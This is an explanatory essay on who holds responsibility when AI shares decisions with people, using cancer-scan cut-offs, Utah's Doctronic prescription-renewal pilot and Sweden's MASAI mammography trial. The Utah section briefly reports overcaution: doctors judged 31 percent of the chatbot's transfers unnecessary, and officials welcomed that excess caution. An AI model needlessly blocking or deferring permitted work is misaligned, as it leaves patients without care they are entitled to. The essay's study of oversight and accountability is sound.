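# AI-Led, Human-Led and Fused Decisions: Who Holds Ethical Responsibility in Medicine, Courts and Driving

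## Three ways to divide a decision between people and AI, and what responsibility means

Hospitals, courts, employers and carmakers use artificial intelligence (AI) in decisions that people used to make alone. In some cases the software's output takes effect by itself, in others a person decides and treats the output as advice, and in others the person's judgement and the software's are combined into a single result. When such a decision harms someone, a court may have to decide who compensates them. Who, if anyone, deserves blame is a separate moral question. Both answers depend heavily on how the people in charge divided the work between people and AI.

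A hospital with a program that estimates the probability of cancer from a chest scan could divide the decision between the program and a radiologist in three ways. In an AI-led decision, the program's output takes effect unless a person steps in, or it determines what the person will look at. For example, the program could clear every scan that scores below a cut-off, so that the radiologist opens only the rest. In a human-led decision, the program's output has no effect unless a person adopts it. The radiologist could read every scan with the program's score beside it and write the report herself. In a fused decision, the two contributions merge into one output that neither settles alone, and an outsider may find them hard to separate. The radiologist and the program could each give a probability, and the hospital could recall the patient if the average exceeds 5 percent. If her estimate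 is 2 percent and the program's is 10 percent, the average is 6 percent and the patient returns for more tests, though the radiologist alone would have sent him home.

Suppose a tumour goes unnoticed. The patient's injury is the same under all three arrangements. But if the program cleared the scan, no doctor looked at it. If the radiologist wrote the report, a doctor looked and got it wrong. If the hospital averaged the two judgments, the radiologist may have been right even though the average was wrong.

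### Where the labels come from

The labels "AI-first", "human-first" and "fusion" come from Hamilton Mann, an executive and technology writer who uses "artificial integrity" to mean AI that keeps to human values and social norms as well as doing its task. He set them out for managers in *Time to shift from artificial intelligence to artificial integrity* (2024), published by the Swiss business school IMD. His example of AI-first work is software that searches patient data for health trends. His human-first example is a judge who uses software to analyse earlier cases and their outcomes but keeps the moral and ethical reasoning. His fusion example is an autonomous car whose software handles speed, navigation and obstacles while a human supplies the ethical input, perhaps through a brain–computer interface. A fourth mode, "marginal", covers work that needs little or nothing from either humans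 or AI. The modes need not be permanent, and Mann spends several chapters of *Artificial Integrity* on moves between them, such as from human-first to AI-first.

In an interview in Bruce Rosenstein's *Complete Archive*, Mann reduced the difference between the AI-led and human-led modes to whether AI or human intelligence takes precedence. But "precedence" is vague, and his examples give it different meanings. In searching records for trends, it means doing the processing, and somebody still has to act on the trend. In the judge's case, it means having the final say. In the car, the person handles the ethics and the software handles the driving, which looks more like a split than a merger.

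*Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (Fragiadakis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three similar modes, AI-centric, human-centric and symbiotic, by how people allocate tasks. In the AI-centric mode, the system leads the decision with minimal human intervention, and information flows mostly one way. In the human-centric mode, people keep the main authority to decide and use AI as an aid. In the symbiotic mode, people and AI share decisions and continuously give each other feedback.

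This division matches Mann's modes in outline but not in its examples. Fragiadakis and colleagues give "learning to defer" as a key example of symbiosis. Engineers train a program to pass a case to a person when the program is likely to do badly on it, so each case has one decider. If the program keeps a patient's scan, that patient gets an AI-led decision, even if the partnership looks balanced to the hospital. Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, adopt the same three modes and note that people often call the human-centric one "human-in-the-loop". Yet in the human-in-the-loop system they model, the program's confident outputs become final decisions and only the uncertain ones reach a reviewer. Nearly the same design is therefore called symbiotic in one work and human-in-the-loop in the other, and there may be no human involved in the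 decisions about most of the people it affects.

Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces the confusion to two computing pioneers. In 1960, J.C.R. Licklider imagined the computer as a colleague, and in 1962, Douglas Engelbart described it as part of a system for extending a person's own abilities. Later writers took up the terms "symbiotic" and "augmented" intelligence from them, and Tong finds that some treat the two as synonyms while others insist on keeping them apart. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, found similar confusion over "human-AI team". They sorted 53 experimental papers and found five distinct kinds of team under that name. In one study, a person and a face-recognition program admit staff to a building, and in another, two people and an AI fly a photographic reconnaissance mission. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings about one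 kind of team apply to another, and the same doubt applies to claims about responsibility.

### Three questions inside the word "first"

The labels "AI-led", "human-led" and "fused" combine three things that can vary independently: whose judgement comes first, whose judgement stands if nobody does anything further, and whether anyone can later distinguish the human's contribution from the AI's.

Clinical researchers use "AI-first" to describe only when the physician sees the AI's prediction. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) describes "AI-first assistance" as giving the physician the case and the prediction together; the physician reviews both and makes the final decision. In "AI-follow-up", the physician judges the case before the AI adds its suggestions, and in "request-driven" assistance, the AI contributes only when the physician asks. All three are human-led. A hospital manager who has read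 Mann and a clinician who has read the trials could therefore agree to adopt an "AI-first" system with opposite understandings of who makes the final decision.

Order may well influence what the physician concludes, but responsibility usually depends more on the default, meaning what happens if the human does nothing. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) separates decision support, where AI recommends and a human decides, from oversight, where AI decides and a human supervises. It proposes that support should be judged on measures that include the quality of people's overrides, and oversight on how many errors the supervisor catches and how long the supervisor can keep paying attention. The distinction goes back at least to 1978, when Sheridan and Verplank drew up a scale of ten levels of automation. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons,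 Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that at the middle levels the human may decide, approve the machine's decision or veto it. If the supervisor falls asleep, a system that needs approval takes no action, while one that is subject only to a veto carries out every decision.

A single hiring process can be human-led for some applicants and AI-led for others. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) analyses a process in which a program ranks the applicants, a meeting draws up a shortlist and a hiring manager makes the final choice. Formally, this is a human decision with AI support. But in the version that relies most on AI, only applicants above a cut-off in the ranking go forward, and no human sees the others. Say 400 people apply and the cut-off admits 40. The process is human-led for those 40, but the ranking alone rejects the other 360. The decision is not fused, because a log of scores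 and votes would show exactly what the program and the people each contributed. Even so, if one of the 360 asks the hiring manager for reasons, the manager will never have seen the application.

The same thing happens in medicine. Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, report work by Dai and Singh that compares using AI as a gatekeeper, screening patients before a specialist does, with using it as a second opinion after the specialist. Dai and Singh concluded that gatekeeping suits low-risk patients because it cuts unnecessary treatment, and that a second opinion suits high-risk patients because it makes a missed diagnosis less likely. One clinic could sensibly use both, with a patient's risk group determining whether the decision is AI-led or human-led. Afroogh and colleagues also separate initiative (who starts a task), control (who oversees it)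 and final authority, and a designer can give each of these to a different party.

Whether anyone can separate the person's contributions from the AI's depends partly on record-keeping. The hospital that averages two probabilities can keep both numbers. Separating contributions is harder after a long exchange. Irons and colleagues reserve "collaboration" for sustained back-and-forth in which each round builds on the last. After a dozen such rounds, the person who signs the result may not know who contributed which idea.

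Joint decisions can be fully traceable, however. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested an arrangement in which a person and a program judge the same case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this by pairing up judgements that people had already made in ten datasets, with tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. In every dataset, the arrangement was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. It needed the tie-breaker in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. This is a fused decision in the sense above, because neither the first person nor the program settles the matter alone, yet every vote is on record.

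### Causing harm, deserving blame, owing reasons and paying

"Responsible" has several meanings, and a good deal of argument about AI comes from sliding between them.

Causal responsibility is the thinnest. Something is causally responsible for an outcome if it made a difference to it, and a faulty cable can be that. Schölkopf and Jin give one way of measuring the difference. Let $\phi$ be a bad outcome such as a missed tumour, $a$ the choice to deploy the AI with human review, and $a'$ the choice to rely on humans only. The score for choosing $a$ is

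$$\delta(a,a') = \max\{0,\; P(\phi \mid a) - P(\phi \mid a')\}.$$

If doctors alone would miss 10 tumours in 1,000 scans and the mixed system misses 13, then $\delta$ is 0.003. If the mixed system misses 8, $\delta$ is zero. Schölkopf and Jin call this quantity blameworthiness, and they multiply it by a discount of at most 1 when the new system is cheaper or faster. The formula doesn't specify how large a saving excuses how many missed tumours. Someone has to choose the discount, so the calculation is no longer purely causal.

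For a particular harm, they ask whether the human-only system would have avoided it. If so, they assign responsibility to the AI and to whoever designed the mechanism that flags cases for review. If humans would have made the same mistake, the reviewer is responsible if the case was flagged, and the AI and the designer are responsible if it was not. This rule is useful because it includes the designer, whom a hospital inquiry could easily overlook. It also assigns some responsibility to the AI itself, which makes sense as an account of what caused the harm but is much more contentious as blame.

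A person is morally responsible for an outcome when it is fitting to praise or blame her for it. This usually requires more than having made a difference to the outcome. The control condition requires that she could have acted otherwise, or at least that she would have done so had she seen good reason to. The knowledge condition requires that she knew what she was doing and what might follow, or that she ought to have known. For example, ignorance does not excuse a doctor who never read the warning. Schölkopf and Jin list intention alongside causality and knowledge, though people also commonly blame those who cause harm through carelessness, without intending it.

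Both conditions are matters of degree, and a formal right to decide guarantees neither. Irons and colleagues cite the principle that people should have control over the decisions for which others hold them responsible, above all when the stakes are high. They also describe the "out-of-the-loop error", in which a person who has been left out of the process must suddenly correct the machine, but doesn't know enough about the situation to do so. As for knowledge, Berger and colleagues assembled data on cases in which people's own view conflicted with the AI's advice. People mostly kept their own view, in 66 percent of the cases in which the AI was right and 80 percent of those in which it was wrong. Not all of these people were experts, and some of the tasks were as simple as rating the mood of beer reviews, so specialists may do better in their own field. Still, people who say "the doctor could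 have overruled it" assume that she could tell good advice from bad, and they seem to overestimate that ability.

Answerability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to those it affects, and a person can have it without being to blame. The head of a screening service owes a patient an explanation of why nobody looked at his scan, even if she joined last month and the policy that allowed it was sensible. Legal liability is a duty, enforced by law, to compensate for harm or be punished for it. It can also exist without moral fault. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for the damage a defective product does, however careful the manufacturer was. So after one missed tumour, the program's score may be a cause while the radiologist is blameless, the head of the service is answerable and the hospital's insurer has to pay compensation.

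### The value choice in a cut-off

A decision combines estimates of fact, such as the probability that a scan shows cancer, with ethical judgements, which are choices between values, such as how many false alarms to accept for each cancer found. Software can make the ethical part hard to see because it is built into a setting. In an invented example, a program scores scans from 0 to 100 for 10,000 people, of whom 60 have cancer.

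| Cut-off score | Cancers found | Cancers missed | False alarms | Extra false alarms per extra cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | 20 | 300 | – |
| 60 | 50 | 10 | 900 | 60 |
| 40 | 55 | 5 | 2,400 | 300 |

Lowering the cut-off from 80 to 60 finds ten more cancers and frightens 600 more healthy people, some of whom will go through a biopsy. Lowering it again finds five more cancers and alarms another 1,500 people. The first change causes 60 false alarms for each extra cancer found, and the second causes 300. More data would help with facts such as how many of the extra cancers would have been fatal and how often a biopsy goes wrong, and a better program would improve every row of the table, but someone would still have to decide how many false alarms are acceptable to find one more cancer.

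The choice takes a neat form if the program gives honest probabilities. Let $B$ be the benefit of catching a cancer and $C$ the cost of a false alarm, on whatever common scale one can bear to use. Recalling a patient whose probability of cancer is $p$ brings an expected benefit of $pB$ and an expected cost of $(1-p)C$. Recall is worthwhile when the benefit is the larger, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

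A hospital that uses a 5 percent cut-off for recalling patients is therefore acting as if finding one cancer were worth 19 false alarms. With a 1 percent cut-off, the figure is 99. By using either cut-off, the staff accept its trade-off, even if they have never discussed it.

People usually make this choice before any particular patient arrives. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) borrows a distinction from Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit between first-order and second-order decisions. Choosing which path to take at a fork in a trail is a first-order decision. Choosing how to decide, whether by a rule, by habit or by asking someone, is a second-order decision, and one option is to delegate to an adviser, human or AI. In screening, the vendor, the hospital or a regulator may set the cut-off as part of a second-order decision, and the radiologist makes first-order decisions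 within it. She can be excellent at reading scans and still have had no say in the trade-off between missed cancers and false alarms that she applies.

### Four terms from the debate

A responsibility gap occurs when a harm seems to call for blame, but nobody meets the conditions for blame. The standard example is a system that learns from data and then does something its makers could not foresee and its users could not prevent.

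"Moral crumple zone" is Madeleine Elish's term for a human who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. The name comes from the part of a car designed to collapse in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, blaming the nearest operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

Meaningful human control has two requirements. The system must change its behavior when the relevant human reasons change, and its actions must be traceable to a person who understands both the system and their own role in it. Placing a bored employee beside a stop button may not meet either requirement.

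Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It includes acting on a wrong output and overlooking a problem because the machine raised no alarm. People don't always show this bias. In the datasets of Berger and colleagues, they often made the opposite mistake and rejected correct advice.

### Four questions for any arrangement

Four questions help establish who is responsible for what: who made the value choices, who could have changed the outcome, who must give reasons to the person affected, and who pays for harm. Knowing whether a system is AI-led, human-led or fused is not enough to assign these responsibilities.

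For the scan that the program cleared and no doctor saw, the value choice was the cut-off, so it belongs to whoever set or approved that number, perhaps a committee that met two years earlier. The radiologist on duty could not have changed the outcome, because the scan never reached her screen. The people who could have changed it are those able to lower the cut-off or have doctors check a sample of the cleared scans. The hospital owes the patient reasons, and a score of 38 is not much of a reason unless someone can also defend setting the cut-off at 40. The hospital, the vendor or an insurer may have to pay the claim, depending on local law and their contracts.

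## Prescription renewals by AI in Utah

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI chatbot decides whether to renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The chatbot belongs to Doctronic, a New York startup that also runs a telehealth service. Doctronic and the state plan to start with a human-led service and make it AI-led in stages. The website and the questions will stay much the same, and the main change will be what happens to a prescription if no doctor acts.

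US law limits prescribing to licensed professionals, so Doctronic needed an exemption. Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024, partly to grant exemptions for limited trials. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms of Doctronic's exemption. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its heading.

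### From request to renewal

A patient opens a free account and proves her identity through an outside verification company. She then photographs an old prescription label or pill bottle. The software reads the drug and dose, checks that the name is hers, and searches Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, a doctor licensed in Utah takes over.

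If the records match, the chatbot asks why she takes the drug, whether it is working and whether she has noticed side effects. It also asks about her other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and any blood tests the drug requires. The software compares her answers with clinical guidelines, then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days and sends it to her pharmacy, or transfers her to a doctor. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose. She can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and can also refer it to a doctor. Transferred patients see doctors who work for Doctronic's telehealth service, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

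The drug list in the agreement has 192 entries, from vitamins and hay-fever tablets to antidepressants, diabetes drugs and blood thinners. Two were later removed: a headache remedy containing butalbital, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The list contains no controlled substances, a legal category that includes opioid painkillers. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), it also excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is not strict, because the memorandum also proposes laboratory tests for patients on certain blood thinners and on the diuretic chlorthalidone.

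The agreement sets out three phases.

| Phase | Patients | When a doctor reviews the AI's renewals | If the doctor does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every one, before it reaches the pharmacy | The patient gets no drug |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every one, afterwards | The patient gets the drug |
| 3 | All later patients | A sample of 5 to 10 percent each month | The patient gets the drug |

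The service is therefore human-led in phase 1 and AI-led from phase 2 onward. A doctor who then spots a mistake can still warn the patient, but the patient may already have taken the tablets. Transferred cases are human-led throughout.

The state has since made phase 1 harder to leave. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately, after Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. If the groups match the nine classes in the drug list, doctors will check at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list can advance.

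Even so, 250 is a small number for detecting rare harms. If a fraction $p$ of renewals is dangerous, the chance of seeing none in 250 is $(1-p)^{250}$. That chance is still about 5 percent when $p$ is 0.012, so a group could pass with no dangerous renewals among its 250 even if about one in 80 were dangerous overall.

### The first five months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's figures for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and transferred the other 28 percent to a doctor, for instance because the patient needed new lab tests. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of the recommendations and wanted more information in the other 9 percent. They considered 31 percent of the transfers overcautious.

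Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend renewing 720 and transfer the other 280 to a doctor. Doctors would accept about 655 of the recommended renewals and hold back about 65. Of the 280 transfers, about 193 would need a doctor and 87 would not. In phase 1, doctors review all 1,000 requests. In phase 3, at the same rates, they would review the 280 transfers and a small sample of the renewals. That sample would include only about three to six of the 65 renewals that a doctor would have held back, and those patients would already have their drugs by the time of the review.

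A doctor may ask for a test result even when a renewal is not dangerous. About three months into the pilot, officials wrote in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that they knew of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had analysed each disagreement between its system and the doctors and rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. Officials also said they did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

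The 91 percent figure should be treated with some caution. Doctors judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a symptom the chatbot hadn't asked about. They also seem to have been Doctronic's own doctors, since the agreement refers to the company's "in-house licensed physicians" and does not require outside reviewers. Officials have begun an independent evaluation, according to *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board. They also report in the slides that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. If so, 91 percent may be close to the highest rate anyone could expect, though two doctors can agree and both be wrong.

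The figures measure agreement with doctors, not how patients fared afterwards, so they also don't support the claim by Doctronic's co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, that the system is "infinitely safer than a human doctor." Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* relays the claim from Politico.

Deciding what agreement rate is high enough is a value choice, like setting the cut-off for a cancer scan. The signed agreement makes the rate a benchmark but sets no minimum. For newer pilots in which AI starts a treatment, such as acne cream, the state requires a rate of at least 95 percent, and two independent doctors must approve every early prescription. Doctronic's 91 percent would fall short of that rate, although renewing a drug is a different task from choosing one.

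### An "autonomous" system with a doctor's approval

Many people could reasonably have believed that no doctor was involved. The Utah Department of Commerce called the system "autonomous AI" in its January announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* described renewals "without human oversight", and in July Constantin's *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026) said the chatbot renewed prescriptions "without a doctor". Yet that same month, the Associated Press reported that doctors still reviewed every order and that Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon. Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) correctly reported from the start that humans would oversee the early renewals and autonomy would come later.

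The state's wording blurs the change of phase. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy assures patients that a licensed physician signs and approves every refill, "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system." The same doctor's name could appear on the prescription in both cases. But in phase 1 a doctor approves each patient's renewal, whereas under a protocol a doctor has approved a set of rules and may never see the patient's answers.

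The 12-month agreement ran until October 2026. Doctronic could ask for an extension of up to a year, and the office has said that any continuation would need a new decision. The office has not said in its published answers whether it granted an extension or whether any group of drugs has reached phase 2. The July report of full review is the latest firm evidence of the pilot's phase, and there is no firm evidence that the AI had begun to renew prescriptions alone by December 2026.

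### What the state agreed not to enforce

Under the agreement, Utah's Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses and disciplines doctors, promises not to enforce some of the state's prescribing laws, though the laws do not change. It will take no action against Doctronic for letting software authorise renewals, which could otherwise count as practising without a licence. It also treats the software as meeting several duties of a telehealth provider, if the software follows the agreed steps.

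One exemption affects answerability, because the AI does not have to produce a medical record and make it available to the patient, as a telehealth provider normally would. Doctronic promises to log every decision point for review, so an explanation of a bad renewal should exist. But the agreement gives the patient no right to see the log, though other laws might.

The division also promises not to discipline a doctor who relies on the AI solely by being the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. This protection probably matters most from phase 2 onwards, because a doctor who reviews a case before approving it does more than serve as the named prescriber. The promise is hard to reconcile with the office's statement that licensed professionals "carry responsibility for what the tool does" and that their licensing standards are unchanged. The state has shielded a named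 doctor who never saw the case from professional discipline, though not from a patient's lawsuit, which makes her less of a moral crumple zone than she might appear.

Doctronic bears most of the remaining responsibility. It must monitor and operate the system properly, and injured patients keep their legal remedies against it. The two state agencies decided the pilot was worth the risk, but Doctronic must cover any claims against them that result from it.

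### Malpractice insurance and the terms of service

Doctronic has taken out malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The state now requires every company in the programme to carry insurance for AI-related harm or to insure itself. This makes it more likely that someone can pay an injured patient, but it doesn't settle what the patient must prove when the software made the mistake rather than a particular doctor. Some laws on driverless cars go further and specify which company is legally responsible.

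Doctronic's terms of service seemed to disclaim much of the liability that the insurance was meant to cover. In its May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy found a clause stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and another denying any doctor–patient relationship. The terms also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Doctronic charged $4 per renewal, so for a patient who used only that service, the cap would be $200 unless they bought more than 50 renewals in six months. It is unclear whether a court would have upheld the cap.

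Officials proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. They argued that Doctronic was in effect exercising the clinical judgement that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. They have since listed updated terms among the pilot's improvements and now bar companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar on the state's healthcare AI advisory group, still found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries, TechTarget reported.

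Suppose a man who takes the blood thinner apixaban has noticed black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding. The chatbot never asks about them, the renewal goes through and he has a serious bleed. In phase 1, the doctor who approved the renewal could have asked, and could be blamed if a careful doctor would have asked. In phase 3, there is a good chance no doctor saw the case. The people who could have prevented the harm are those who allowed apixaban onto the list without making sure the chatbot asked about bleeding. State officials proposed requiring such a question in May, months after the launch. The man could sue Doctronic in either phase, but in phase 3 his argument would be about how the chatbot's questions were designed.

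### The medical board, the state and the FDA

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on regulating doctors, learned of the pilot only after it had started. On April 20, 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a new review of the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without one, it warned, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It also objected that the state had not consulted it before starting the pilot.

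State officials refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and that the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor reviewed every decision. That is a good defence of phase 1, but the board objected to refills without clinical reassessment, and the officials intend to relax that review. For the later phases, they answered that Doctronic must first show consistent safety, so the dispute still depends on what the reviews can detect and who conducts them.

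The board later formed a working group that meets with the AI office. According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), member James Sutton complained at its June meeting that the discussion had started with how to do this rather than whether to do it. Another member, William Hamilton, stressed liability and accountability.

The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, while states regulate the practice of medicine. Doctronic considers its AI part of the practice of medicine, but some experts believe it falls under the FDA's authority. In January the agency declined to comment and said the matter was outside its purview. By July it had signalled it did not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked for the FDA's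 permission. If the FDA does not intervene, the decision to let the software act alone rests with Utah. The state's agreement with Doctronic makes the company responsible for obtaining any federal approval it needs.

### The ethical judgement in a renewal

Whether a drug still suits a patient is mostly a factual question, but deciding how much to check before renewing it is partly an ethical one. Each extra check may catch a problem, but it may also leave the patient without medicine.

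A renewal visit can also serve as a check-up. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News that a patient may mention a headache or a rash during the visit, and the clinician then has to work out whether the drug is causing it. Doctronic's chatbot asks about symptoms but cannot examine anyone. The original prescriber may also lose track of the patient. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported that Doctronic does not tell that doctor about the renewal and leaves patients to do so, although the renewal does appear in Surescripts.

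Many patients, however, were already getting renewals without a check-up. State officials point out that doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills without the prescriber's approval. They cite an estimate of about 125,000 American deaths a year linked to not taking medicines as prescribed. Doctronic also limits how many times a patient can renew before seeing a clinician in person or by video.

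Whether to require a visit depends on how often each harm occurs, which the pilot has not yet shown, and on how much each harm matters. Suppose that requiring a visit would reveal a needed change for 20 patients in 1,000 but cause 50 others to run out of medicine. The requirement would be right only if finding one needed change mattered at least two and a half times as much as preventing one interruption.

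Utah officials openly considered whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's full health record. They admitted that such records matter most in managing chronic disease, which is what the pilot is for. A strict rule would have required either the record or a free video appointment with a doctor. Officials worried that this would shut out people without a regular doctor, about 22 percent of Utah adults by one estimate, so they recommended that Doctronic encourage both options but let patients decline. They favored caution on transfers to doctors and called the AI's excessive caution "appropriate and welcome".

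Doctronic shaped the judgement too, by proposing the drug list and the workflow. Outside clinicians persuaded the state to remove some riskier drugs before launch. In phase 1, the reviewing doctor still makes part of the judgement for each patient. When she holds back a renewal until a test result arrives, she decides that the information is worth the delay. From phase 2, the people who wrote the rules have already made that decision for every patient the AI does not transfer.

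Officials also justified not insisting on full records by arguing that the value of the pilot's data probably outweighed the limited remaining risk. Future patients may well benefit from that data, but current users bear the risk. These users must consent to take part, and the agreement requires Doctronic to tell them that they are dealing with an AI, how it will use their data and where to complain. It does not require Doctronic to tell them about this trade-off.

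## Breast screening in which AI sorts the mammograms

Like the first phase of Utah's pilot, in which a doctor checks every renewal, Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial kept a doctor on every case. An AI score determined whether one radiologist or two would read a woman's mammogram. European screening programmes normally use two, because the second reader catches some cancers the first misses, but many countries no longer have enough breast radiologists to do this comfortably. The trial tested whether most women could safely have one reader instead.

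### How MASAI divided the reading

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, a program called Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Mammograms with scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those with a score of 10 went to two.

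In the trial's first report, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) write that radiologists could see the program's score from the start. Seeing a program's assessment first can sway a radiologist's judgment. For scores of 8 to 10, the program also marked suspicious spots, which radiologists displayed after a first look without them. For the 1 percent of mammograms with the highest risk, radiologists had instructions to recall the woman for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They could take difficult cases to a meeting of two colleagues.

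The arrangement is AI-led in allocating attention, because the score determines how many radiologists are initially assigned to a case, but human-led in its conclusions, because only a radiologist can recall or clear a woman. The radiologists used that authority freely, recalling only 38.9 percent of the women with scores in the top 1 percent, according to Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*.

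The women learned about the trial from their invitation letters and could opt out when they arrived, but only 172 did. Sweden's ethics authority waived the usual requirement for written consent.

### Fewer readings, more cancers and the "12% reduction"

Hernström and colleagues reported that radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, an increase of 29 percent. The AI group had 44 percent fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms, 772 compared with 765 in the control group.

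Those figures don't show how many cancers the radiologists missed. For that, the researchers waited two years and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. These tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The ratio is

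$$R = \frac{1.55}{1.76} = 0.88,$$

with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. Roughly speaking, the data fit anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers with AI to 18 percent more.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which is designed to show that a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin the researchers chose in advance. Researchers use this design when the new method's main attraction is something other than better results, such as saving radiologists' time. The MASAI margin was 20 percent, so the method would pass if the top of the confidence interval was below 1.2, and it passed narrowly at 1.18.

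The trial would have shown that AI reduced interval cancers only if the whole confidence interval had been below 1, but its upper end was well above 1. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 41 percent of such trials.

Many reports nevertheless presented the ratio of 0.88 as a 12 percent reduction. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "12 per cent fewer interval cancers". That is true of the women in the trial, where 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group had an interval cancer, but it is not an established effect of the method. A radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) treated it as an established effect, calling the reduction "clinically relevant". HealthDay's *AI-assisted mammograms catch more hard-to-detect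 breast cancers, clinical trial shows* (2026) gave the public the 12 percent figure, while a week later HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) used the more accurate "noninferior". An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly described the reduction as nonsignificant.

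The evidence for higher sensitivity, meaning the share of cancers that screening catches, is stronger. It was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without, and specificity, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared, was 98.5 percent in both groups. The sensitivity figures follow from the counts:

$$\frac{338}{338+82} = 80.5\%, \qquad \frac{262}{262+93} = 73.8\%.$$

Doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other group, a difference of 65, although random assignment should have produced two groups with about the same amount of cancer. If the 76 extra cancers found at screening would otherwise have surfaced within two years, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, but it had 11 fewer. Chance may explain part of this. Many of the extra cancers were probably slow-growing ones that a later screening would have caught, and some might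 never have harmed the woman. Diagnosing such harmless cancers, known as overdiagnosis, is a harm of screening because it leads to unnecessary treatment. Hernström and colleagues found some reassurance in the types of tumour. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade growths confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless.

### The value choices in the margin and the cut-off

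Lång and colleagues say they chose the 20 percent margin by considering both radiologists' workload and the number of interval cancers. A 20 percent increase over the control group's 93 interval cancers, the most the researchers would tolerate, would have meant about 19 more women with interval cancers. The AI group needed 48,444 fewer readings, so at that limit AI would have saved about 2,600 readings for each additional interval cancer, or 52 hours of work at the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume. Radiologists could spend that time on patients with symptoms, but whether saving it justifies the risk is a value choice.

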